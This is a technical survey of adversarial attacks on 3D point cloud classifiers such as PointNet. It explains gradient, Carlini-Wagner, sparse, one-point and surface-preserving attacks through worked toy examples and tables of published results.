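Zhang and colleagues' attack takes the same steps as Liu and colleagues' whole-cloud attack. The standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the true class, so its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. Raising the loss and lowering p therefore move the points in the same direction, and normalising the gradient removes the difference in size. The attacks differ in their budgets, as Liu and colleagues use L2 distance and Zhang and colleagues use one-sided Chamfer distance.

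### Moving one point at a time

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) was originally designed for images and tries to change as few pixels as possible. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's output changes with each input coordinate. Liu and colleagues adapted JSMA to choose whole points and made it untargeted.

For each coordinate of each point, the attacker computes how fast the true class's output and the sum of all the other outputs change as the coordinate changes. If the two rates have the same sign, the coordinate's score is zero, because moving it would raise or lower the true class's output and the sum together. Otherwise, its score is the product of their absolute values. A point's score is the sum of its three coordinates' scores.

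The attacker takes the point with the highest score and moves each of its coordinates by 0.5, in whichever direction favours the other classes. Moving the point changes the scores, so the attacker recomputes them before choosing the next point. Liu and colleagues repeated this ten times.

If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so any rise in the true class's output comes with an equal fall in the sum of the others. The signs are therefore always opposite, and the score is the squared length of the point's gradient. The procedure simplifies to choosing the point with the longest gradient at each step.

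In the toy network, A, B and C tie for the highest score. Moving C down by 0.5 lowers the margin to 0.5. Moving C again, or moving A or B by 0.5, then brings the margin to zero. D scores zero and would be chosen only after another point fell below it.

Changing all three coordinates by 0.5 moves a point a distance of 0.87. Moving ten different points once each would give an L2 of 2.7, close to the measured average of 2.6, so the attack mostly picked a new point each time instead of pushing the same one farther.

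### What the first tests found on PointNet

Liu and colleagues attacked only clouds that the victim model had classified correctly, about 90% of the ModelNet40 test set. Their iterative attacks used ten steps. They also trained and attacked PointNet on 16 hand-picked classes with more distinctive shapes, because some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart.

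| Attack on PointNet | ε | Success, 40 classes | Success, 16 classes | Average L2, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole cloud | 1 | 58.8% | 39.8% | 1.0 |
| Ten steps, whole cloud | 1 | 90.1% | 74.2% | 0.6 |
| One step, per point | 0.05 | 40.0% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Ten steps, per point | 0.05 | 88.1% | 64.5% | 0.7 |
| JSMA, ten steps | 0.5 per coordinate | 56.4% | 40.9% | 2.6 |

Repeating the step raised the whole-cloud attack's success rate on the full 40-class set from 58.8% to 90.1% and more than doubled that of the per-point attack. On the 16-class set, it also reduced the average movement, from 1.0 to 0.6 for the whole-cloud attack and from 1.2 to 0.7 for the per-point attack. The extra success therefore came from moving the points in better directions, not from moving them farther.

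The printed formula applies the full ε at every step, so ten steps of 1 could move the cloud by up to 10. Because the average was only 0.6, Liu and colleagues probably divided ε among the steps. The total would then have come to less than 1 because successive steps pointed in different directions.

With one step, the whole-cloud version succeeded more often than the per-point version on both sets of classes, even though it moved the points less. This fits the toy example, in which equal movements waste part of the distance on points that matter less. After ten steps, the gap on 40 classes was only two percentage points, so an attacker can use the per-point version to avoid outliers with little loss of success.

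With 40 classes, JSMA succeeded slightly less often than a single gradient step applied to the whole cloud, but it changed at most ten points. Changing that few points was enough to fool PointNet on more than half of the clouds it had classified correctly.

Every attack was less successful on the 16 distinctive classes than on the full ModelNet40. Some of the errors on the full set are probably confusions between similar objects, which require only small changes to the points. But the attacks also worked without such pairs. In targeted tests on the 16 classes, with a larger L2 budget of 5, Liu and colleagues tried every class as the target for each cloud. The iterative whole-cloud attack produced the target class 79.6% of the time on average, and PointNet's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.0%.

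### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget instead of the type of step. They attacked the full PointNet, with alignment networks, which had an accuracy of 89.20% on the ModelNet40 test set without an attack.

| Chamfer budget | Accuracy under attack | L2 if the attack uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86.58% | At least 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 59.21% | At least 0.64 |
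| 0.03 | 39.38% | At least 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 29.25% | At least 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 9.25% | At least 1.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.00% | At least 1.92 |

The smallest budget had little effect, and the next one cut the remaining accuracy by more than a quarter. At a budget of 0.06, PointNet misclassified every cloud. That budget lets points move an average of about the typical gap between neighbouring points, which is about 0.055.

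Zhang and colleagues' results make PointNet look harder to attack than Liu and colleagues' results do. Liu and colleagues' ten-step whole-cloud attack fooled PointNet on 74.2% of the clouds from the 16 distinctive classes, with an average L2 of 0.6, equivalent to an average Chamfer distance of at most 0.019. With a Chamfer budget of 0.02, Zhang and colleagues' attack removed only about a third of PointNet's accuracy, even though it was tested on all 40 classes, which should be easier to confuse. Since the two attacks take the same kind of step, the difference probably comes from the step sizes, the number of steps or how the classifiers were trained. Zhang and colleagues' figures are best read as the damage that one attack did at each budget, since a better-tuned attack could do more.

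### Step counts, budgets and accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use more steps than the ten used in 2019. Alonso and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps. Pang and colleagues ran their transfer attack for 200 steps of size 0.01, using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each coordinate. Those 200 steps could add up to a movement of about 2, far more than the limits of 0.18 and 0.45 common in recent work, so the limit rather than the number of steps determines how far a point can go.

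In 2026, Alonso and colleagues confirmed that iterative attacks are also stronger than single-step ones on scans of real objects. An undefended PointNet had 67.77% accuracy on ScanObjectNN. One FGSM step reduced this to 26.13%, BIM to 2.05% and PGD with an L∞ budget to 1.53%. FGSM removed about 61% of the accuracy and the two iterative attacks about 97%, a gap similar to the one Liu and colleagues found on CAD models.

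PGD with an L2 budget left the same network with 40.22% accuracy. The two kinds of budget allow very different amounts of movement, so this result does not show that L2 attacks are weak in general.

Huang, Li and colleagues (*3D-ANC*, 2025) reported that the iterative gradient attack reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 86.2% to 1.6%, using clouds of 2,048 points. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) reports a 99.68% success rate for the same type of attack. Jung and colleagues (2026) found somewhat less damage, with PointNet's accuracy falling to 12.5% under the iterative attack and 11.7% under PGD.

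| Attack on undefended PointNet | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Alonso and colleagues) | ScanObjectNN | 67.8% | 26.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps, L∞ (Alonso and colleagues) | ScanObjectNN | 67.8% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps, L2 (Alonso and colleagues) | ScanObjectNN | 67.8% | 40.2% |
| PGD (Jung and colleagues) | ScanObjectNN | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| PGD (Jung and colleagues) | ModelNet40 | 87.6% | 11.7% |
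| Iterative gradient (Jung and colleagues) | ModelNet40 | 87.6% | 12.5% |
| Iterative gradient (Huang and colleagues) | ModelNet40 | 86.2% | 1.6% |

PointNet can't be relied on to keep the roughly 10% accuracy that remains in some rows. When Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) tuned each attack for the highest possible success in *Less Is More*, both PGD and the iterative gradient attack fooled PointNet on 100% of clouds, on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN.

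Poor settings can make a gradient attack so weak that an undefended classifier looks robust. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with the default settings of a public code repository, and it lowered the accuracy of an undefended PointNet++ only from 92.06% to 89.79%. Another point-shifting attack from the same repository reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.08%.

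Attacks that all reach a 100% success rate can still be compared by how much they move the points. In Tang, Hao and colleagues' tests on ModelNet40, PGD moved 1,003 of PointNet's 1,024 points, with an L2 distance of 2.8. The iterative gradient attack was just as successful but moved only 670 points, with an L2 distance of 1.2.

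## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack work on points?

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It includes the size of the change in the quantity it minimises, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a budget in advance. A gradient attack, by contrast, raises the loss as far as a preset step size or budget allows. Xiang and colleagues adapted C&W from images to point clouds in 2018 and used it to shift points and to add them.

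### The original attack on images

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a targeted attack that minimises

distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and c is a positive constant. The function f measures how far the target class is behind:

f(x′) = max( highest score of any other class − score of the target class, 0 )

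The scores are logits, the network's outputs before softmax. f is positive while another class leads and zero once the target class leads, after which only reducing the distance can lower the total. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the advantage over cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which Szegedy and colleagues had used in a similar formula in 2013. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the image further after the attack has succeeded.

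Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with target classes chosen at random. The logit version succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its average distance was 4.35. A version that used probabilities in place of logits succeeded only 44% of the time.

Probabilities work badly because they barely change when the network is confident, so the attack needs a very large c to move at all. Near the boundary, that c is far too large, and the distance has almost no effect on the optimisation. Logits avoid this problem because they change at a fairly steady rate between the original image and the adversarial one.

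The same property let Carlini and Wagner break defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the C&W attack succeeded on every image. Distillation made the logits about 100 times larger, so the gradient through softmax was often rounded to zero and the earlier attacks could not use it to change the image.

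Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can interfere with optimisers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimised w.

The attacker still has to choose c. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the attack fails. If it is too large, the first steps follow f alone and may lead to an unnecessarily large change. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeded. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

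### What changes for point clouds

Xiang and colleagues minimised

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

with the same f. The weight is now on the distance, so λ corresponds to 1/c: a larger λ gives a smaller change but makes failure more likely. Coordinates have no fixed range, so the formula needs no tanh. The main difference is D, which depends on the type of edit.

| Edit | What D penalises | Where the points start |
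|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | L2 distance moved | Their original positions |
| Adding separate points | One-sided, squared Hausdorff or Chamfer distance | Copies of critical points |
| Adding clusters | Each cluster's width, plus 0.1 × its squared Chamfer distance from the object | Dense groups of the target class's critical points |
| Adding small objects | L2 change to the added object's shape, plus 0.2 × its squared Chamfer distance from the main object | The centres of those groups |

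The attack on one cloud runs as follows:

1. Choose a value for λ.
2. Run the cloud through the network and read the logits.
3. Compute f and D, and add them using the weight λ.
4. Use backpropagation to find how the total changes with each coordinate, and move the points a short distance to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, recording the smallest change that produces the target class.
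6. Raise λ if the attack succeeded or lower it if it failed, and start again.
7. After ten values of λ, return the smallest successful change.

Naderi and Bajić call this an optimisation-based attack and contrast it with gradient-based ones. The two differ mostly in name, because step 4 also uses a gradient, but the C&W gradient includes the distance.

### The search on the toy network

In the toy network, the target is the only other class, so f equals the margin while the margin is positive. Suppose D is the squared L2 distance and A, B and C each move by s in the directions that lower the margin. The total is then

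(1 − 3s) + λ · 3s²

Moving a point further reduces f at a constant rate of 1 and increases the distance term at a rate of 2λs. These rates are equal at s = 1/(2λ), where the point stops moving. The margin reaches zero at s = 1/3, so the attack reaches the boundary only if λ is at most 1.5. At λ = 3, it stops at s = 1/6, with a margin of 0.5.

A binary search between 0 and 6 would begin like this, counting a margin of zero as a success:

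| λ | Each point moves | Final margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.5 | Lower λ |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0 | Raise λ |
| 2.25 | 0.222 | 0.333 | Lower λ |
| 1.875 | 0.267 | 0.2 | Lower λ |

Every λ from just above 0 to 1.5 has the same best solution here, so a perfect optimiser would not need the search over λ. A real optimiser takes finite steps, so it can overshoot. With λ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 times the gradient, each point has moved 0.39 by the fourth step, well past the boundary, and then moves back by less than 0.01 per step. In a real network, overshooting like this can also leave the attack stuck at a worse solution.

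Xiang and colleagues' formula for shifting points uses the L2 distance without squaring it. On the toy network, the three arrows together give f a strength of √3 (about 1.73), while the resistance from the unsquared distance is λ however far the cloud has moved. The attack therefore moves the points all the way to the boundary if λ is below 1.73 and does not move them at all if λ is above it.

The distance term also undoes wasted movement. If a large step takes C below D, an iterative gradient attack leaves C there, but C&W pulls it back up until it passes D and affects the output again.

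If an attack stops at a margin of zero, a tiny further change could restore the correct answer. Carlini and Wagner therefore included a setting, κ (kappa), that replaces the 0 in f with −κ, so f keeps falling until the target class leads by κ. They left κ at zero for their main tests. On the toy network, setting κ to 0.2 increases the movement of each point from 0.333 to 0.4 and the L2 distance from 0.577 to 0.693.

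### Shifting points on PointNet

Xiang and colleagues attacked a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest of its 40 classes (airplane, bed, bookshelf, bottle, chair, monitor, sofa, table, toilet and vase) and tried to make PointNet classify each object as each of the other nine. This gave 2,250 object-target pairs.

The shifting attack succeeded on all 2,250 pairs, with a mean L2 distance of 0.3032. If all 1,024 points moved equally, each would move about 0.0095. The mean distance ranged from 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest. Even the highest mean was less than half the L2 budget of 1 that Liu and colleagues allowed their untargeted attacks.

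The attack moved about 80% of the points less than 0.005 and most of the others less than 0.03. If the 80% had not moved at all, an L2 of 0.3032 would mean that the remaining 205 points each moved about 0.021, less than half the typical gap between neighbouring points. Max pooling probably explains much of this unevenness, because the distance term holds non-critical points in place.

### Adding separate points

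To add points, Xiang and colleagues placed copies on top of the object's critical points and then moved them with the optimiser. The copies have no effect at first, because duplicating a point does not change any maximum. A copy of a critical point ties for the largest value of at least one feature, so a small move in the right direction raises that maximum. A copy of a non-critical point would have to move some distance before it had any effect.

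In a PointNet without alignment networks, added points can only raise maxima, so the attack has to add features of the target class to the object and cannot remove any existing features. It still succeeded on every pair with either distance measure.

| | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Points added, on average | 88 | 51 |
| Mean value of D (squared distance) | 0.0105 | 0.00027 |
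| Farthest added point in the plotted distribution | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The count includes only points that ended up more than 0.01 from the original cloud and were critical in the new one. With Hausdorff distance, the other points can move almost as far as the farthest one without increasing the penalty, so the attack uses many points at moderate distances. With Chamfer distance, the attack tends to use fewer points but can place a few of them far away. The Chamfer attack has the smaller D, but its outliers are easier to see.

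Minimising a maximum is also hard. Carlini and Wagner found that when they put L∞ directly into their objective, reducing the largest change allowed another to become the largest, and the attack went back and forth without improving. They fixed this by penalising every change above a threshold and gradually lowering the threshold. Hausdorff distance has the same weakness, and Xiang and colleagues used it without such a fix, so their figures may overstate the smallest Hausdorff distance needed for a successful attack.

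### Adding clusters and small objects

Xiang and colleagues acknowledged that separate points floating around an object would be difficult to create in the real world. They also tested adding one to three compact shapes near the object. A person might take these shapes for ordinary clutter.

These attacks depend heavily on where the shapes start. A shape tends to get stuck near its starting position, because small moves in any direction make the total worse. Xiang and colleagues looked for good positions by studying the target class:

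1. They took eight objects from the target class and found the 32 most important critical points of each, ranked by how many features each point supplies.
2. They pooled these 256 points and ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups closely packed points and discards isolated ones.
3. They kept the largest one, two or three groups, and adjusted each to 32 points by removing or duplicating some.
4. They optimised the points' positions, using five values of λ instead of ten.

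The starting points therefore lie where objects of the target class usually have a surface that PointNet relies on. To make PointNet classify a bottle as a chair, for example, the attack first places points where a chair's critical points are.

For the small objects, Xiang and colleagues used an airplane from the dataset, shrunk to three-tenths of its size and sampled at 64 points. They placed copies at the centres of the same groups and let the optimiser adjust each copy's position and bend its shape slightly. The airplanes represent small drones that an attacker could fly around an object.

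| Added shapes | Success, all pairs | Success, hardest pair of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 78.8% | 4.0% |
| Two clusters | 98.2% | 64.0% |
| Three clusters | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| One airplane | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| Two airplanes | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| Three airplanes | 97.3% | 56.0% |

Success rates vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Each pair of classes has 25 objects, so the 4.0% for one cluster means that the attack worked on just one of them. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks. This is true for shifted points, separate added points and three clusters, but not for one or two clusters or any number of airplanes.

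A single cluster was also not very compact. Its average width was 0.54, more than a quarter of the full width of the cloud, and its squared Chamfer distance was 0.137, so its points were roughly 0.37 from the object. With three clusters, the average width fell to 0.18. Similarly, the L2 change to the airplane's shape was 0.55 with one airplane, or about 0.07 per point, which is a lot for an object of that size. With three airplanes it was 0.02, so they kept almost exactly their original shape.

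### Size and cost compared with gradient attacks

C&W needs to move points much less than the gradient attacks in the previous section. Liu and colleagues' targeted whole-cloud attack had an L2 budget of 5 and reached the chosen class 79.6% of the time. Xiang and colleagues' C&W attack succeeded every time with an average L2 of 0.30. The two papers used different classes and separately trained networks, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even Tang, Hao and colleagues' tuned iterative gradient attack, which only had to produce some wrong answer, moved PointNet's clouds by an average of 1.2.

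Part of the gap comes from how researchers run the gradient attacks. With a fixed ε, the attack doesn't search for a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner tested gradient attacks more fairly by searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the iterative sign method then succeeded every time with an average L∞ of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for C&W's L∞ version. The single-step method succeeded only 51% of the time. An iterative gradient attack that searches for the smallest ε can therefore get much of the benefit of C&W, at least when the change is measured in L∞.

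*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) also found a moderate difference between attacks on point clouds. The attack by Xiang and colleagues succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud, and the iterative gradient attack succeeded almost as often. The Xiang attack changed the surface's curvature less, scoring 0.0051 compared with 0.0072 for the gradient attack.

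The C&W attack requires a lot of computing time. *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (2024) describes typical settings for point clouds as ten search steps of up to 500 iterations each, with a step size of 0.01 and a weight between 10 and 80. These settings require up to 5,000 gradient computations per cloud, compared with ten for Liu and colleagues' iterative attacks.

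Measured times differ less than that. *LG-GAN* (2020) introduced a network that generates a targeted attack in one pass. Against PointNet, the network succeeded about as often as C&W and was about 100 times faster. The network was also at least five times faster than the iterative gradient method, which took 0.275 seconds per object in one version, and had a success rate at least 23.1 percentage points higher. C&W therefore took up to about 20 times as long as the gradient method, or roughly five seconds per object, and succeeded considerably more often. For images, Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attacks were about ten times slower than the iterative sign method.

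C&W takes little compute compared with newer attacks. In timings from *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024), the version by Xiang and colleagues was one of the two fastest because its optimisation is simple. A few seconds per cloud hardly matters to someone attacking a single object, but it matters more to researchers who want to attack all 2,468 test clouds for several networks and defences, or to generate new attacks throughout training.

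### How benchmarks use it in 2025 and 2026

Papers still use these attacks as standard tests, under several names. "Perturb", "3D-ADV" and "C&W" usually mean the attack that shifts points, and "Add" means the one that adds separate points. "ADD-CD" and "ADD-HD" are the Chamfer and Hausdorff versions of "Add".

Most benchmarks have dropped the target class and run the attack untargeted. In that case f becomes the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the attack stops as soon as another class scores higher. Carlini and Wagner described untargeted attacks as faster but often less accurate than trying every target and keeping the smallest change.

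Jung and colleagues ran untargeted versions on undefended networks in 2026. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Network | No attack | C&W shifting | C&W adding points | C&W adding clusters | Iterative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| PointNet++ | 89.1% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.1% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 32.3% |

The PointNet results confirm the 2018 ones, and on ScanObjectNN's scans of real objects the three C&W attacks also left PointNet with at most 0.3% accuracy. Unlike PGD, C&W has no fixed budget and can keep lowering λ until it succeeds, so it should eventually defeat almost any undefended network. How far the points had to move is therefore more informative than the accuracy, but accuracy tables leave it out. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a common L∞ limit for shifting attacks.

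The 80.9% for PointNet++ is surprising for the same reason. Another point-shifting attack in the same test reduced that network to 1.9%, so the higher figure isn't evidence of robustness. Gu and colleagues (2025) ran C&W shifting on their own PointNet++ and got 48.8%, with 52.3% for the Chamfer version of adding points and 34.9% for the Hausdorff version. Poor settings may again be responsible, such as a search that never tries a small enough λ.

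Another possible cause is that C&W stops right at the boundary. Some PointNet++ implementations choose the first centre for farthest-point sampling at random, so the scores vary slightly from run to run. A cloud that only just fools the network during the attack could be classified correctly when the researchers test it. This would fit the pattern in the table, where the cluster attack, which makes much larger changes, did far more damage to PointNet++ than the two attacks that make the smallest changes. A κ above zero would add a margin to allow for this variation.

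Stopping at the boundary is an even greater handicap when the attack has to fool a different network, whose boundary lies elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues found that few of their adversarial clouds fooled other networks. Ji and colleagues, who computed every attack on a substitute network, ranked C&W shifting last of eleven.

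## Can an attack move fewer points or make the movement harder to see?

Most of the attacks described so far change a large part of the cloud, even when each movement is small. An attacker can make the change harder to see by moving only a few points or by keeping the moved points close to the object's surface. Both methods work on PointNet, but an attack on very few points usually has to move them a long way.

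### Choosing a small set of points

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for the fewest points whose movement changes the classifier's answer. They gave each point xᵢ a switch aᵢ, equal to 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays, so its new position is xᵢ + aᵢδᵢ. Their untargeted attack minimises

λ₁ · (number of points with aᵢ = 1) + λ₂ · D + h

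Here D is the distance between the original and altered clouds. As in the C&W attack, h is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class, and is zero once the classifier is wrong.

A count of points has no useful gradient, and there are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024, too many to try. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced each point's on/off switch with a selection weight between 0 and 1, and the count with the sum of the weights, which does have a gradient. Each weight starts at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, chosen at random. After 250 gradient steps, the attack selects every point whose weight is not exactly zero.

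Starting the weights near 0 or 1 helps avoid a loophole in the relaxed problem. A point with a weight of 0.5 and a δ of length 2 moves just as far as one with a weight of 1 and a δ of length 1, but gets half the penalty.

The attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of ModelNet40 clouds and moved 36 points on average, or 3.5% of the cloud. On ScanObjectNN's real scans it succeeded 91.7% of the time with 34 points. The attack can also use the same formula to add points, by starting with copies of existing ones and keeping the originals fixed. That version succeeded on 89.0% of ModelNet40 clouds with 38 added points.

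About half of the points the attack moved were critical points, and about 80% were critical or very close to a critical point. The attack began from a random start and used no information about which points were critical. Starting from the critical points instead reduced the number of points moved on ScanObjectNN from 37 to 29, but also lowered the success rate from 90.2% to 88.0%.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with C&W is less useful for judging which attack is stronger, because they probably ran C&W with poor settings. Their C&W baseline, an untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack, moved 967 points and succeeded only 85.9% of the time. Xiang and colleagues had achieved 100% with targeted attacks, which are harder.

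It is also unclear how far the 36 points moved. Kim and colleagues reported a Hausdorff distance of 0.0188, and their printed formula uses plain distances. But several other attacks in the same table have Hausdorff distances of almost exactly 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared, so the table may list squared distances. If it does, the farthest point moved about 0.14, or two and a half times the typical gap between neighbouring points. Squared distances seem more likely, because 36 points that each moved at most 0.0188 would give an L2 distance of no more than 0.11. Xiang and colleagues' C&W attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.30, although it had to make the classifier predict a chosen class.

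### Moving a single point

In the toy network, moving one point by 1 lowers the margin as much as moving three points by 1/3 each, and the plain Chamfer distance is the same. Kim and colleagues' penalty on the number of points therefore favours moving one. With squared distances, spreading the movement over three points gives a smaller distance, so moving one point is better only if λ₁ is more than a twelfth of λ₂.

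Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, allowed only one point to move. Their attack works as follows:

1. Score every point with integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's answer, and choose the point with the highest score.
2. Set the gradients of all the other points to zero.
3. Use the Adam optimiser to move the chosen point so that the true class's score falls.
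4. Compare the average score over each block of 25 steps with the previous block. If it has risen, add random noise to the point's position to help it escape from a dead end.

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the change in each coordinate by the average gradient along that path. For the toy network, we use a baseline with every point at the origin and score the points by their effect on the margin. A's x₁ changes by 2 and its gradient is 1 along the whole path, so A scores 2. B scores 1, C scores 3 and D scores 0. The scores add up to 6, which equals the margin's rise from −5 at the baseline to 1 at the real cloud.

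The ordinary gradient gives A, B and C the same score because it measures only the effect of a tiny movement. Integrated gradients gives C the highest score, which is a good choice here because moving C can lower the margin by 2.5 before D becomes the highest point. Moving A can lower it by 1.5, and moving B by only 1.

On ModelNet40, moving one point fooled PointNet on 98.7% of the clouds it had classified correctly. Liu and colleagues' JSMA attack, which moved up to ten points, had succeeded on 56.4%. The one-point attack's success rate fell to 82.5% when it used ordinary gradients to choose the point, and to 56.1% without the added noise. The full one-point attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

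Making the classifier predict a chosen class by moving one point is much harder. Tan and Kotthaus succeeded 58.5% of the time when the target was the class with the second-highest score, but only 20.9% of the time for a random target and 6.3% for the lowest-scoring class. Their second method, the critical traversal attack, starts with one point and adds another whenever it fails. It succeeded on random targets 97.7% of the time, using ten points on average.

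| Untargeted attack on PointNet | Points moved, on average | Success | Reported Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 36 | 89.4% | 0.0188, probably squared |
| Critical traversal, with a distance penalty (Tan and Kotthaus) | 6 | 99.6% | 0.67 |
| Critical traversal, no distance penalty | 2 | 100% | 0.82 |
| One point | 1 | 98.7% | 0.85 |

The one-point attack's Hausdorff distance of 0.85 is most of the cloud's radius and about 15 times the typical gap between points. A single point that far from the surface is so easy to detect that a simple outlier check flagged 98.6% of the attacked clouds. Tan and Kotthaus considered the distance acceptable because it averages 0.488 along each axis, about a quarter of the full coordinate range.

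Max pooling helps explain why the point moves so far. Moving a point outwards can keep raising a feature's maximum, while moving it inwards lowers the maximum only until another point has the highest value. In a separate test, Tan and Kotthaus adjusted whole clouds to maximise one class's score and found that the score rose mainly because a few points moved far outwards.

The attack is much weaker on images. Tan and Kotthaus tried it on ResNet18, an image classifier, by changing one pixel in pictures of handwritten digits. This worked on 1.2% of the pictures when the pixel stayed within the normal greyscale range, and on 51.7% when it could take any value.

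### Keeping points close to the surface

The simplest way to prevent outliers is to limit how far each point can move. Liu and colleagues set the limit to the average distance between nearest neighbours in the original cloud. On the 40-class PointNet, this limit reduced the success rate of their iterative whole-cloud attack from 90.1% to 77.0%. On the 16 distinctive classes, the rate fell further, from 74.2% to 45.2%.

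The printed formula sets every movement to that limit, including movements that were already shorter. But the attack's average L2 was only 0.4, too small for hundreds of points to have moved that far, so the code presumably shortened only the movements that exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the points on the CAD model's surface, which is a mesh of triangles. After the attack moves a point, projection brings it back to the plane of the triangle it came from:

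projected point = p′ − n · [ n · (p′ − t) ]

Here p′ is the moved point, t is a corner of the triangle and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the triangle. The part in square brackets is the point's height above the triangle's plane. If the projected point lies outside the triangle, the attack moves it to the triangle's edge.

Projection cut the success rate to 26.0% on 40 classes and 4.3% on the 16 distinctive ones. With larger movements, the rate levelled off at about 30% to 40% on 40 classes. The attack can no longer change the object's shape, only how densely points cover each part of it. That limits the attack on PointNet, whose features mostly record whether a region contains any surface. The method also needs the original mesh, which a scanner does not provide.

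### Penalties for rough surfaces

Wen, Lin and colleagues argued in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) that people notice changes to point clouds more easily than changes to images. Texture and shading can hide a little noise in a photograph, but a bare point cloud has neither. People therefore judge its shape mainly from its outline and depth, and a few points sticking out make the outline look spiky.

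The KNN attack (2020), named after k-nearest neighbours, adds penalties to the C&W objective for the Chamfer distance from the original cloud and for the average distance between each point and its neighbours. A stray point has distant neighbours, so the second penalty pulls it back. In tests reported in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, KNN still fooled PointNet on 99.7% of ModelNet40 clouds. But points can stay close together and still form a bumpy surface, and Wen and colleagues described the KNN attack's results as rugged.

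Their own attack, GeoA3, penalises changes in curvature directly. It estimates the curvature at a point p from its k nearest neighbours q:

curvature(p) = average over q of | (q − p) / ‖q − p‖ · n |

where n is the surface normal at p. On a flat surface, every neighbour lies at right angles to the normal, so the curvature is zero. If the neighbours are 0.055 away and p rises by 0.02, the value becomes 0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.055²), or about 0.34.

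GeoA3 compares the curvature at each altered point with that at the nearest original point, squares the difference and averages the results. In the flat example, the raised point adds about 0.117 to the total before averaging. The same movement adds only 0.0008 to the squared, two-sided Chamfer distance, about 150 times less. The curvature penalty therefore discourages small bumps that barely change a distance measure.

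The full penalty is Chamfer distance plus 0.1 times Hausdorff distance plus the curvature term. Wen and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy in place of C&W's f. GeoA3 made PointNet predict the target class in 100% of cases, so the penalty did not reduce success when there was no defence. After outlier removal dropped 20% of the points, only 11.7% of the attacks still worked.

More recent attacks use similar penalties. *Topo-ADV* penalises changes in surface normals and curvature but lets the attacker change the object's topology, such as its holes and separate parts.

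### Sliding points along the surface

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, restricted the direction of movement instead of adding a penalty. Their attack, SI-Adv, moves each point within its tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface at that point. It does not need a mesh:

1. Estimate each point's normal from the positions of its neighbours.
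2. Rotate the point's coordinate system so that two axes lie in the tangent plane and the third follows the normal.
3. Compute the gradient and set its third component to zero.
4. Move the points, convert them back to the original coordinates and repeat with newly calculated planes.

The gradient's two remaining components, (g₁, g₂), give the best direction to move a point within the plane. The length of this vector, √(g₁² + g₂²), measures how sensitive the classifier is to that movement. A point whose gradient is parallel to the normal does not move.

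SI-Adv fooled PointNet on 99.8% of ModelNet40 clouds with an L∞ limit of 0.16. Its Chamfer distance was about a third of the iterative gradient attack's and two-thirds of the C&W shifting attack's. It took 1.3 seconds per cloud, compared with 4.9 for C&W. After outlier removal, 97.4% of its attacks still succeeded.

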